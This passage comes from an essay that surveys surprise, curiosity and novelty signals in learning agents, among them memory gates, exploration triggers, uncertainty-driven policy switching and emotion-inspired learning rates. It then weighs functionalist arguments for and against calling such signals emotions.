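Storing clips, however they were chosen, accounted for more than half of the gain in correct answers. Choosing them by surprise added another 3.5 points and was the only selection method that made answers about time more accurate.

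The same score divided everyday videos into events better than any competing method but did badly on Olympic sports, where it reached 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best method reached 0.64. Noticing that a triple jumper has gone from running to jumping takes knowledge of the sport. The score also doesn't fall with repetition, so something that keeps reappearing will keep triggering storage. The robot's route had already been recorded, so the signal could affect only the answers.

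In other designs, the signal depends on how an event affects the robot's actions. These designs use vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *AURA* (Chen, 2026) adds a 4,224-byte memory and a learned gate that opens only when an observation would change the next action. On artificial recall tasks, it matched the accuracy of the best other fixed-size memory with five to six times fewer writes. When Chen made the same number of writes at random or regular intervals, success fell from 100% to about 37%.

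The gate made no real difference to a robot policy's success on long manipulation tasks. The robot completed 14 of 60 episodes with it, 14 without it, and 13 with a memory that stored everything. The gate did cut the number of memory writes to a seventh. Unlike human surprise, it would not register a magenta ball that didn't affect the next movement.

*When Plans Change, Remember* (Smelova, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2026) uses changes of plan as the signal. In one task, a robot sees a coloured object, the object disappears, and the robot later has to pick out the matching one. The policy might plan eight movements, carry out four and then plan eight more, so the end of the old plan and the start of the new one cover the same four moments. The program measures how far the plans differ over those moments and how much the camera's view has changed. If the total is unusual for that task, it stores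 an earlier frame and runs the policy again with the new memory.

This worked poorly at first. With a strict threshold, one policy stored the coloured object in fewer than 20% of episodes and another never did. A looser threshold raised these rates to 48% and 85%. Storing only frames that looked different from those already in memory brought the second policy to 100% over 50 episodes, but the robot's own arm kept making old scenes look new. Masking the arm during the comparison cut the number of writes from 336 to 169. Smelova and colleagues report that the right frame was still in memory when the robot needed it, but they don't report in their main results whether the robot then chose the right object.

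In the cognitive-evolutionary model, surprise comes first and leads to new plans. In this agent, the policy has already changed its plan when the program computes the signal, so the signal partly records a change that has already happened. It can still cause another change of plan, because the second pass may produce different movements before any weights change. The signal therefore affects memory and, with this qualification, plans.

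### Dropping a plan or switching mode

A signal can also decide when an agent stops pursuing its task and starts exploring. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021), in *When Should Agents Explore?*, gave an Atari agent two modes. In one, it pursued points. In the other, it acted at random or pursued RND novelty, depending on the experiment. The trigger was the gap between the reward that the agent had expected a few steps earlier and what it had received and still expected:

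$$D = \big|\,V_{\text{then}} - (R_{\text{since}} + V_{\text{now}})\,\big|$$

Here $V_{\text{then}}$ is the earlier estimate, $R_{\text{since}}$ is the reward received since and $V_{\text{now}}$ is the current estimate, with the usual discount on later reward. Suppose the agent expected 10 points five steps ago, has received 2 since, and now expects 3 more. Ignoring the discount, $D$ is 5. $D$ measures only error in predicting reward, so an agent that predicted its points correctly would stay in its current mode even if a magenta ball rolled past. The threshold also adjusts to keep the average rate of switching at a set level. The agent therefore switches about equally often in a calm game and a chaotic one, whereas a person is surprised more often in a chaotic place.

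Across seven games, periods of exploration within an episode worked better than single random moves or whole exploratory episodes. It is less clear that the trigger helped. In one comparison on Frostbite and Gravitar, an agent that explored 10% of the time in ten-step bursts learned better when the trigger timed the bursts than when they came at regular intervals. Across the wider set of variants, Frostbite was the only game where an informed trigger clearly beat its uninformed equivalent, and the only agent that escaped a dead end in Phoenix did not use a trigger.

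The signal interrupts what the agent is doing and changes its goal without changing its weights. But this switching happens only while the agent collects experience for learning. Pîslar and colleagues scored a version that always pursued points.

A more direct test compares using uncertainty to switch between policies with using its reduction as a reward. In *Learning actionable information landscapes for multimodal active sensing in hawkmoths*, Sharafeldin, Sponberg and colleagues (2026) simulated a moth that searches a flower for its nectar opening by sight and touch. A perception model estimates the hidden facts about the flower and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. An exploring policy takes over when uncertainty rises above an upper threshold, moving the head and tongue to gather information, and a second policy goes for the nectar when uncertainty falls below a lower threshold.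 The comparison agent has a single policy, with the reduction in uncertainty added to its reward.

The switching agent learned faster and succeeded more often on funnel-shaped flowers and on flat flowers with a cross pattern. On flat flowers without a pattern, the two agents ended up about equal. The switching agent also beat a version that changed policy at a fixed time, so the benefit came partly from the signal and not just from having two modes. But when the experimenters degraded the moth's vision on funnel-shaped flowers, some of the other agents did better.

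This gate also comes closer to confusion than ensemble disagreement does. Suppose sight puts a feature of the flower at 2 and touch puts it at 6, each with a variance of 1, and the model weights them equally. The combined estimate is 4, with a variance of 5. If the two senses agreed, the variance would be 1. A conflict between the senses can therefore push the agent into exploring, which might resolve the conflict. A version of the gate that ignored such conflicts did worse on flat flowers with a cross. But the agent keeps only the combined estimate of 4, so its policies don't receive the two conflicting readings.

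*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that holds a planned sequence of steering and pedal movements and normally extends it by one step at each moment. The program also keeps a running total of a surprise score. When the total passes a threshold, the driver discards the whole plan and searches for a new one.

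In one run, the car ahead began to brake at 0.8 seconds. The simulated driver perceived this at 1.4 seconds, the total passed the threshold at 2.0, and its own car began to slow at 2.2, 1.4 seconds after the car ahead began to brake. Across many runs, the model's braking times closely matched a published summary of human braking times. In a harder scenario, an oncoming car drifted into the driver's path, and most people in a driving simulator crashed. The model crashed in 82% of runs, and in 52% when it could consider ten times as many plans.

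Surprise here measures how bad the present plan looks, given the driver's preferences for avoiding crashes, staying in lane and keeping up speed. It doesn't measure failed predictions, so an odd but harmless sight at the roadside would not add to it. In people, however, a mismatch between expectation and event produces surprise whether the event is good, bad or neutral. The model's timing matches human timing partly because Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit two of their three scenarios.

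If an experimenter applied the removal test to this model by replacing the score with a typical positive constant, the total would still climb to the threshold, but at a steady rate. The driver would then make a new plan at regular intervals, whatever the other cars did.

### One score for memory and manner of speaking

Mouchon presents two small systems as uses of a single idea, that a novelty score can control both learning and behaviour. The first classifies images. A small network predicts a full description of each image from a partial view, and the size of its error is the surprise. The system stores only images with high surprise and occasionally replays them to update the classifier, a step Mouchon calls sleep.

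After learning 1,000 kinds of object in sequence, the system classified 83.5% of the oldest kinds correctly with sleep and 65.8% without it. The best possible figure was 84.4%. Surprise contributed much less than sleep did. Storing only surprising images gave 84.2%, against 83.7% for storing everything, and Mouchon treats the difference as noise. Storing only surprising images did halve the space the memory needed. These results come from single runs.

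The second system is a conversational model that can see images, and its surprise score comes from a different calculation. The program compares a new item with everything in memory and takes one minus the best match, after adjusting for how alike unrelated things usually look. The score then selects an instruction for the model:

- Below 0.35, the model answers confidently from the stored fact.
- Between 0.35 and 0.65, it suggests an answer and says that it is unsure.
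- Above 0.65, it describes only what it can see, says the thing is new to it and asks for an explanation, which the system then stores.

The adjustment was essential. Without it, a truly new image scored 0.39, which fell in the middle range, and the model began to produce made-up content.

Mouchon tested the score on a mix of 15 concepts the system had learned and 15 it had never encountered, and repeated the test eight times. The measure was how often a new concept scored as less familiar than a known one, where 0.5 is chance. The score, calculated from text, reached 0.97, while the model's stated confidence reached 0.62. The probability the model gave to the answer "yes, I know" reached only 0.29, because it answered that it knew invented things as readily as real ones. On images the gate added less, since the plain model also declined to name every object it couldn't know.

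This conversational system comes closest of these designs to having one signal with several effects. One score influences how the model answers and prompts the exchange in which the system learns something new. The model's weights never change, so the removal test gives a clear result. If the score stayed at 0.14, a typical value for a known item, the program would describe every new thing to the model as familiar.

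Mouchon's title refers to surprise as one signal, but the two systems are separate programs with different scores. The score also reaches the model as a written instruction, which makes it a propositional signal rather than an emotion signal in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's terms.

### Three signals for three settings

Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS) borrows most openly from the psychology. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, adds three running scores to a standard learning algorithm called PPO. "Stress" builds up when rewards fall short of expectations, and it raises the learning rate. "Curiosity" is the average recent error of a forward model, and it adjusts how random the agent's actions are. "Confidence" is high when the agent's value estimates are steady, and it limits how far each update can move the policy. The learning rate follows

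$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 5\tanh \sigma_t)$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the stress score. Zero stress gives the base rate of 0.0003, and a stress of 3.5 gives almost six times that.

Tiwari trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, then roughly tripled gravity and doubled the pole's mass after 500 episodes. The EILS agent recovered in 45 episodes, averaged over five runs. Plain PPO never recovered, but it had little chance because a fixed schedule had already reduced its learning rate almost to zero. EILS without the effect of stress is a fairer comparison, since by the formula it would keep learning at the base rate. That agent also failed to recover, though Tiwari gives no figures for it. In the full EILS agent, stress stayed at about 4 even after recovery, which kept the learning rate near its maximum, whereas human surprise subsides once a person has adjusted.

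Tiwari's account of curiosity is contradictory. The formula makes the agent act more randomly when its curiosity score is low, as if it were bored, but in discussing a maze experiment, Tiwari says that randomness falls when the score drops. The EILS agent succeeded in 89% of the maze runs, compared with 55% for an agent with an RND bonus, but the contradiction makes it hard to say why.

All three settings belong to the learning algorithm, so a frozen EILS agent would act the same without the scores. Each score also adjusts only one setting. Despite the emotional vocabulary, the answer for EILS is yes only on the question about learning.

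### How many readers each signal has

| Design | What the signal measures | What it changes | Questions answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Replay | Model loss and lack of use | Choice of training data | Learning |
| Never Give Up | Novelty, within and across episodes | Reward and policy input | Several readers; plans untested |
| *Worth Remembering* | Departure from recent video | Clips stored | Memory |
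| Chen's gate | Error in the predicted action | Writes to memory | Memory |
| Smelova and colleagues | Change between successive plans | Frames stored, second planning pass | Memory; plans in part |
| Pîslar and colleagues | Error in expected reward | Exploring or pursuing points | Interruption, plans |
| Sharafeldin and colleagues | Uncertainty about the flower | Which policy acts | Interruption, perception, plans |
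| Driver model | How bad the current plan looks | Keeping or replacing the plan | Interruption, plans |
| Mouchon's conversational system | Distance from stored items | Manner of answering, what it learns | Memory, plans, several readers |
| EILS | Three separate scores | Three learning settings | Learning |

Counting yes answers can overstate how widely a design's signal acts. Discarding a plan and making another is a single event, but it counts as a yes to both the question about interruption and the one about plans. The simulated moth also gets a yes to the question about perception, because its exploring policy moves its sensors, but all three effects follow from one switch between two policies. Most designers connected one signal to one process, whereas the fibres that carry noradrenaline reach most of the brain. The fact that a designer chose the connections is not a problem in itself,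 since evolution laid down those fibres.

A recurrent agent might also develop its own surprise variable during training, without a designer building one in. None of these studies looks for such a variable inside a curiosity-trained agent and then alters it. Smelova and colleagues come closest, finding an event signal in plans that their policy already produces. But that policy learned from demonstrations, and they mostly measured its outputs, not its internal state.

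Such a study could freeze the weights of a Dreamer-type agent, record its recurrent state and the size of the gap between prior and posterior at each step, and fit a simple decoder that estimates the gap from the state. The experimenter would then shift the state in the direction the decoder associates with a large gap while the agent crosses bare floor, and cancel that part of the state when the ball appears. If the shift made the agent stop and turn its camera, and the cancellation made it pass the ball without reacting, the agent would have an internal surprise signal that nobody designed. A successful decoder alone wouldn't show this, because a network can carry information that its later computations don't use.

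## Arguments for and against calling these signals emotions

The main argument for machine emotion is functionalist. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than its material, much as anything that catches mice counts as a mousetrap. Applied to curious agents, the argument goes:

1. An emotion is whatever state plays a certain causal role.
2. The role of an epistemic emotion is to register a failure or gap in knowledge and to reorganise processing to close it.
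3. Some world-model agents have a state that plays this role.
4. So some world-model agents have epistemic emotions.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. All three have serious objections.

### Feeling and the body

Defining emotions by their causal role seems to leave out how they feel. William James argued in the 1880s that without the racing heart, shallow breath and trembling, fear would be only a cold judgment of danger. Moerland and colleagues summarise Antonio Damasio's later theory as holding that emotions result from bodily sensations that mark an event, or an imagined option, as beneficial or harmful. An agent in a simulated arena has no heartbeat or breathing to feel, so both theories seem to count against calling its signals emotions.

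Functionalists can answer Damasio fairly easily. In his theory, bodily sensations matter because they give feedback about what is desirable, and a signal from another source could do that too. James is harder to answer because he holds that the sensations *are* the emotion, so nothing can replace them just by having the same effects.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, try to bring feeling inside functionalism. They are developing an agent that has to meet three competing needs to stay "alive" in a virtual world, and they argue that feeling is a mechanism with three features:

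- Feelings are good or bad *for* someone. A lack of oxygen in a burning building is bad for the animal trapped there but not for the universe.
- Feelings differ in kind. An animal that is 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated isn't 16/20 "in need", because if it only tried to bring the total down, it might avoid the flames and suffocate.
- Feelings are selective. A lecturer with a filling bladder usually notices it only when the lecture ends.

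Solms and colleagues argue that an agent with such states, which has to infer its own condition from limited signals, plausibly feels something. They predict that it would keep returning to a place whose signals once meant that a need was being met, even after the place stopped meeting it. Animals do something similar when they return to where they received cocaine. A critic could say that this only shows a hijacked reward signal. Solms and colleagues reply that the same description fits human addiction, and that the behaviour can't settle whether the agent feels anything. An agent with a faulty sensor that reported cocaine as food would behave the same way, so the question has to be decided by examining the mechanism behind the behaviour.

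Solms and colleagues are looking in the right place, but their argument has a gap. They deliberately use "subjective" in a modest sense, calling a state subjective if it is good or bad from the organism's own standpoint. Someone can accept that their agent has such states and still ask whether it feels like anything to have them. Solms and colleagues answer that feeling is nothing more than having such states, which James would deny.

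Even if Solms and colleagues are right, their account doesn't support calling the curious agents' signals emotions. An agent exploring an empty arena has no needs and can't run out of anything. Its curiosity bonus is also multiplied by a fixed weight and added to task reward, and Solms and colleagues argue that needs can't be merged this way. Their own agent does use a single score to choose between plans, but it computes that score from a model that keeps the needs separate.

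Many functionalists avoid the problem by dropping the claim about feeling. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial emotion as the technical integration of emotion states into a system's representations and decisions, and adds that this does not directly imply human-like feeling. This makes the first premise easier to defend, but "the agent is surprised" then means less than most people would assume.

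### Thermostats and optimisers

An ordinary thermostat registers a gap between the actual temperature and the chosen one, and acts to close it. That isn't a gap in knowledge, so the thermostat doesn't fit the second premise. But a thermostat could learn how fast the house warms up. If it predicted that 20 minutes of heating would add 2 degrees and then measured a gain of 0.5, it would lower its estimate of the heating rate. It would have registered a failed prediction and revised its model. Some real thermostats also interrupt heating when the temperature drops suddenly, because they treat the drop as a sign of an open window.

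Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the size of a network's weight changes during training, could be called emotional on similar grounds, but few people would say that an optimiser or a thermostat is surprised. A simple optimiser might double its step size whenever the error rises above its recent average. Tiwari's "stress" score, which raises an agent's learning rate when rewards are lower than expected, is much the same mechanism with an emotional name.

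A functionalist could accept that thermostats are very slightly surprised, but then it would hardly matter that a world-model agent is surprised too. The better reply is to make the functional role of surprise more demanding, so that it requires every stage of human surprise, from interruption to revised beliefs. Neither thermostats nor any of the agents described so far go through all of these stages.

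The role that defines surprise has to exclude thermostats without excluding creatures that clearly are surprised, such as infants. Infants may bang or drop an object that seemed to break the laws of physics. They can't describe their mistake, but they act on the particular thing that went wrong. A fair standard would therefore be that the response depends on what the agent failed to predict, not just on how large the failure was.

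The optimiser fails this standard because it doubles its step size whatever caused the error. The thermostat fails it too, since it would respond to a cold bottle next to its sensor as if a window were open. An ordinary curiosity bonus doesn't meet the standard at all. Mouchon's conversational system does better because it asks about whatever is unfamiliar. The simulated hawkmoth also comes closer, since uncertainty about a flower makes it gather more information about that flower.

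### Learning from a signal and being in a state

Most emotional signals in learning agents work by changing the reward. The 2025 survey *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* notes that researchers frequently use emotional variables this way. A signal that only adds to reward can't change what an agent does once it has stopped learning, so it seems too limited to play the role of an emotion.

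Broekens argues in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* that using a fear signal to alter an agent's intrinsic reward or the randomness of its actions may help the agent on average over its lifetime. But this use misses the biological function of fear, which is to make an animal flee or freeze immediately. Freezing gives the animal time to take in more information, which helps only if the world changes while it waits.

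Broekens lists three ways an emotion can influence an agent's choice of action. It can change the values of the actions, a setting such as how randomly the agent chooses, or the reward the agent learns from. The first two can affect the very next action.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, built an alternative to the reward route. They train one network to act under any mixture of three goals: achievement, energy and safety. They then freeze it and train a second network to choose the mixture in each situation, rewarding it for long-term survival. Suppose exploring is worth 4 for achievement and −2 for energy, collecting a battery is worth 5 for energy, and neither affects safety. With weights of 0.7 on achievement, 0.2 on energy and 0.1 on safety, exploring scores 2.4 and the battery 1.0. If the weights on achievement and energy are swapped,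 exploring scores −0.6 and the battery 3.5.

The agent can therefore change its priorities without learning anything new. In a survival task, it outperformed the fixed-weight strategies that Liu and colleagues tried, so changing its priorities helped. But the trigger is the agent's situation, such as low energy, rather than a gap in its knowledge. The design shows how an epistemic signal could take control of an agent, though it contains no such signal.

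Defenders of the reward route can reply that a bonus eventually reshapes the whole policy. After enough training, it may change where the agent turns its camera, what its recurrent state retains and which rooms it visits. This effect is perhaps wider than that of any single surprise on a person.

But a change made by training isn't a state the agent is in. Similarly, a habit of shaking out one's boots every morning, kept up long after finding a scorpion in them, isn't surprise. Surprise fades, while a trained policy stays the same until further training changes it. The trained agent's tendency to explore is more like Cecile's lifelong interest in baroque music, which Meylan calls a disposition, not an emotion.

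This distinction is less sharp than it looks, because some agents learn after every step. Suppose an agent values approaching a ball at 0 and leaving it at 0.1. It approaches and gets a bonus of 2. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, the value of approaching rises to 0.2, so the agent approaches again. The bonus has changed the next action by changing a stored value, and it seems arbitrary to dismiss this because engineers call that value a weight and not a state. If so, the fundamental problem with the reward route is that it is narrow, not that it is slow. The bonus has made one action more attractive, but it hasn't made the agent drop a plan, look harder at the ball or ask why it was there.

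### A number asks no question

A bonus of 2 is the same whether the agent failed to predict a ball's colour or its weight. A person curious about the colour would look at the ball, and one curious about the weight would pick it up. If curiosity has a question as its content, as Carruthers holds, a single number can't be curiosity.

This objection is much weaker for surprise, because in the cognitive-evolutionary model the mismatch signal doesn't specify what the mismatch is about either. People know what they are surprised about because attention and memory supply that information. So a number could serve as a surprise signal if the rest of the agent connected it to the event.

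For curiosity, an agent would need something more, and one option is a separate error for each feature it predicts. The agent that bumped into a heavy ball was wrong about both the distance to the wall and whether something was in the way, but its bonus merged the two errors. An agent that received them separately could tell which feature to investigate.

Even that isn't quite a question, because a question also has possible answers. An agent in the place of the monkey that saw someone hide food in one of two boxes could assign a probability of 0.5 to each box, work out that opening box A would give it 1 bit of information about where the food is, and open the box for that reason. It would represent the food's location as a variable with two possible values and be driven to settle between them, which is close to the content that Carruthers describes. The simulated moth has some of this, since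 it estimates hidden facts about a flower and explores while unsure of them. So the objection counts against a scalar bonus, but other machines could meet it.

### One error under several names

Researchers in this field give different names to the squared difference between two lists of numbers. They call it a loss in a world model, novelty when it compares the outputs of a fixed network and a network trained to imitate it, and curiosity or surprise when it compares a predicted next state with the actual one. Because the arithmetic is the same, the emotional name can seem to be only the programmer's choice.

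Separate names make sense for an error in copying a random network and an error in predicting the next moment, because the two respond to different events. But "loss" and "curiosity" can describe the same error in the same forward model. The difference is then how the program uses the error, and a functionalist should expect that to matter.

Broekens asks why a particular signal should count as an emotion and gives rival formulas for a person's sense of control over a situation. One compares the value of the present situation with the value of the next, which reflects how completely the agent has learned how its world works. Another measures the gap between the best and worst values available next, which reflects the agent's freedom of choice. The two can give different results, since an agent in a one-way corridor that it knows completely still has no choice. Broekens considers them equally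 plausible.

Joy seems to resemble the temporal-difference error, the gap between the reward an agent expected and the reward it got or now expects. Both fade with repetition and depend on how much one expected the reward, and dopamine signals in the brain correlate with each of them. Broekens asks whether these similarities mean that joy *is* the temporal-difference error, though he has proposed elsewhere that the error can model joy and distress.

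He is also an author of a newer label for the same error. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, want to help people who teach robots and wrongly conclude that a failing robot isn't learning. They examined 816 statements in which observers explained how learning agents worked, including "It didn't learn anything". Their remedy is a signal called Insight, which stands for an "Aha!" moment:

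$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_{t-i}|$$

Here $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error and $N$ is the number of recent steps over which the program averages, which they set to 5.

Hilpert and colleagues tested their Insight formula on a simulated cleaning robot that earns 0.5 points for removing a patch of dirt and loses 1 for breaking a vase. If all the robot's value estimates start at zero, its first patch of dirt adds 0.5/5 = 0.1 to Insight, and its first broken vase adds 1/5 = 0.2. The formula therefore treats breaking a vase as twice as much of an "Aha!" moment as cleaning up dirt. Hilpert and colleagues intended this, because they want to show how much the robot is learning, whether the outcome is good or bad.

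The formula doesn't always measure learning. If a reward is +1 or −1 at random, the best estimate is 0 and the error is always 1, so Insight would stay at 1 even with nothing left to learn. This problem wouldn't appear in the experiment because the cleaning robot's rewards are fixed. Human insight is also the sudden solution of a problem after a period of being stuck, but the formula doesn't require that period. Hilpert and colleagues accurately describe the human "Aha!" as a conceptual metaphor. A functionalist shouldn't call Insight an emotion at all, because people can read it but no process in the robot uses it.

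The agent that Assunção, Castelo-Branco and Menezes (2023), in *Self-mediated exploration in artificial intelligence inspired by cognitive psychology*, built has "surprise" and "pride" by formula. They modelled it on the trivia studies by Vogl, Pekrun and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. A network learns to recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly.
2. It then gets new digits, half of which have wrong labels, so it makes "mistakes" that it could not have avoided.
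3. A formula combines its accuracy on one digit with a confidence score. "Surprise" is high when confidence is high and accuracy is low, or the other way round. "Pride" simply rises with accuracy.
4. A second network, the actor, receives this emotion score as its only input and decides how many more images of the same kind to examine.
5. The actor's reward depends on whether accuracy on the larger batch is better than on the single digit, and on whether surprise falls or pride rises.

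The program sets the confidence score to a randomly drawn high value instead of using the classifier's own score. Assunção and colleagues trained 250 agents with each emotion. With surprise, 217 agents learned to explore more when the score was higher, and the other 33 learned to explore less. On average, exploration increased by 15.4% with surprise and decreased by 2.8% with pride. Assunção and colleagues consider this a match with the human studies.

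There is probably a simpler explanation. Half the labels are wrong, so accuracy on a large batch is about 50%. Accuracy on a single digit is 0% after a mistake, so a larger batch will almost certainly look better, and 100% after a success, so a larger batch will look worse. An actor that maximises reward should therefore examine more images after a mistake and fewer after a success, whether the score is called "disappointment" or "input 1". The human participants, by contrast, wanted to know why they had been wrong.

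The score has a stronger claim to being an emotion than a curiosity bonus in one respect, because it reaches the actor directly and can change what a frozen agent does. The label "pride" has an additional problem. Broekens points out that pride, shame and anger require a concept of agency, which reinforcement-learning agents don't inherently have. An agent's accuracy can therefore rise without the agent attributing the improvement to itself.

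Broekens proposes testing the emotion labels. Each test would combine a learning task, a prediction about which emotion should emerge, and a change whose effect on that emotion psychologists already know. For example, fear should weaken after repeated safe passages along a slippery cliff. The same method could work for epistemic emotions. A signal called surprise should fade with repeated exposure to static, as a person's surprise would, and a signal called curiosity should be low for hopelessly difficult things. Raw squared error fails both tests, while learning progress passes the second.

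Such tests would make labels much less arbitrary, but they mostly check what sets off a signal. An external meter with no effect on the agent could pass them all. To justify calling a signal an emotion, researchers would also have to show that it affects the agent.

### Two agents with the same policy

Suppose one agent, the explorer, learns to approach unfamiliar objects because of a novelty bonus. Engineers then train a second agent, the copy, to imitate the explorer until both give the same probability to every action after every possible history. They turn off learning in both agents and put each in an arena with a magenta ball, which both approach. Is the explorer curious, and is the copy?

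| View | Both frozen | Explorer resumes learning with its bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour decides | Same answer for both | Different answers once their behaviour differs |
| Present causal role decides | Same answer if their internal workings match | Only the explorer has a bonus at work |
| Origin decides | The explorer is curious and the copy is imitating | The same as when frozen |
| Solms and colleagues' account of feeling | Neither feels anything, because neither has needs | Neither |
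| James's bodily feelings | Neither has an emotion | Neither |

On the view about present causal roles, the explorer could be surprised while its copy was not, even if they behaved identically, because they might work differently. In principle the copy could be an enormous table that lists what to do after every history, whereas the explorer might have developed an internal marker for unexpected events.

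Some functionalists think that what a state is *for* depends on why it came to exist. Wang (2025), in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, uses "functionalist" in roughly this way, treating emotions as systems that evolved to serve survival and reproduction. On such a view, the explorer approaches the ball because approaching new things brought it novelty in the past, while the copy approaches it because doing so matched its teacher's behavior. This explains well where the two habits came from, but it is less convincing about what is happening now, since it could make two internally identical agents differ in whether they are currently curious.

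If the explorer starts learning again, its novelty bonus for the ball shrinks with each visit and it gradually approaches the ball less often, whereas the copy approaches it as often as before. This looks like the difference between being curious and acting curious. But the novelty bonus belongs to the training program, so anyone who calls the explorer curious because of it must count the training program as part of the agent. That seems reasonable for an agent that learns throughout its life. An agent that is used without the program after training no longer has any curiosity that depended on the bonus.

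### Who holds which position

Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the boldest claim, that fun is the intrinsic reward a learner gets for becoming better at predicting or compressing what it observes. He has developed this theory since the 1990s. On this theory, a joke is funny because the punchline first defies the listener's expectations and then turns out to fit the story, so the listener learns something small. A file-compression program that adapts to a long document also improves, but it doesn't have fun, because it gets no reward for improving. The theory therefore depends entirely on reward, so it shares the problem that reward may not change what an agent is currently doing.

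Yann LeCun expects machine emotions to come from a different design. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed an agent with a built-in "intrinsic cost", a number for how bad its present state is, and a trainable critic that predicts future costs. He compared the intrinsic cost to pain, pleasure and hunger, and the critic to fear and elation, and concluded that such machines would inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. He later called emotions an "inseparable component of their design", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*.

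This design avoids one objection to curiosity bonuses because the cost influences behaviour while the agent acts, not just during training. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest estimated future cost and carries out the first one. But satellite navigation also searches for the route with the lowest cost, in minutes, and this is not considered evidence of emotion. LeCun's examples are also not epistemic emotions, so even if they count as emotions, that would not show that surprise or curiosity signals do.

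Moerland and colleagues make a more practical case. They want emotion models to help agents learn, to show people what state a robot is in, and to give psychologists a place to test theories. They insist that the emotions they study are tied to features of the decision problem, such as the value of a situation, rather than "learned", and these emotions may persist after learning has finished. Fear of a cliff could persist because the cliff remains dangerous. Prediction error and novelty mostly disappear as the agent learns, so they can't persist in the same way. Broekens takes the practical case further, saying that even an emotion signal with no effect on the agent would help people understand it.

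Wang models curiosity differently, proposing a network in which units that don't yet represent anything start with a small positive value. Activating these units is attractive, so the system seeks out things it has no concept for yet. This is closer to a novelty bonus than to a prediction error. The model is theoretical, and Wang doesn't claim to fully explain emotion.

The newest work is divided on whether such agents could feel anything. Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that feelings or bodily responses emerge from their system. Solms and colleagues think an agent built on their principles may plausibly feel something. They also cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues that consciousness depends on being alive but, by their account, accepts that robots with energy needs and bodies to maintain could be artificially alive and have real artificial consciousness. A curious agent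 without energy needs or a body to maintain would not meet the conditions of either Seth or Solms and colleagues.

Other sceptics object that artificial emotions can be unhelpful or dishonest. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a robot assembly task in which people found an apologetic, expressive robot more personable but took much longer to finish with it than with a neutral one. It also reports Sherry Turkle's warning that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship". These criticisms concern machines that display emotion to people. A novelty bonus that nobody sees can't mislead anyone in that way, but an insight signal could, because it is meant to be shown to teachers. A teacher who believed that the robot had just had an "Aha!" moment might wrongly credit it with understanding.
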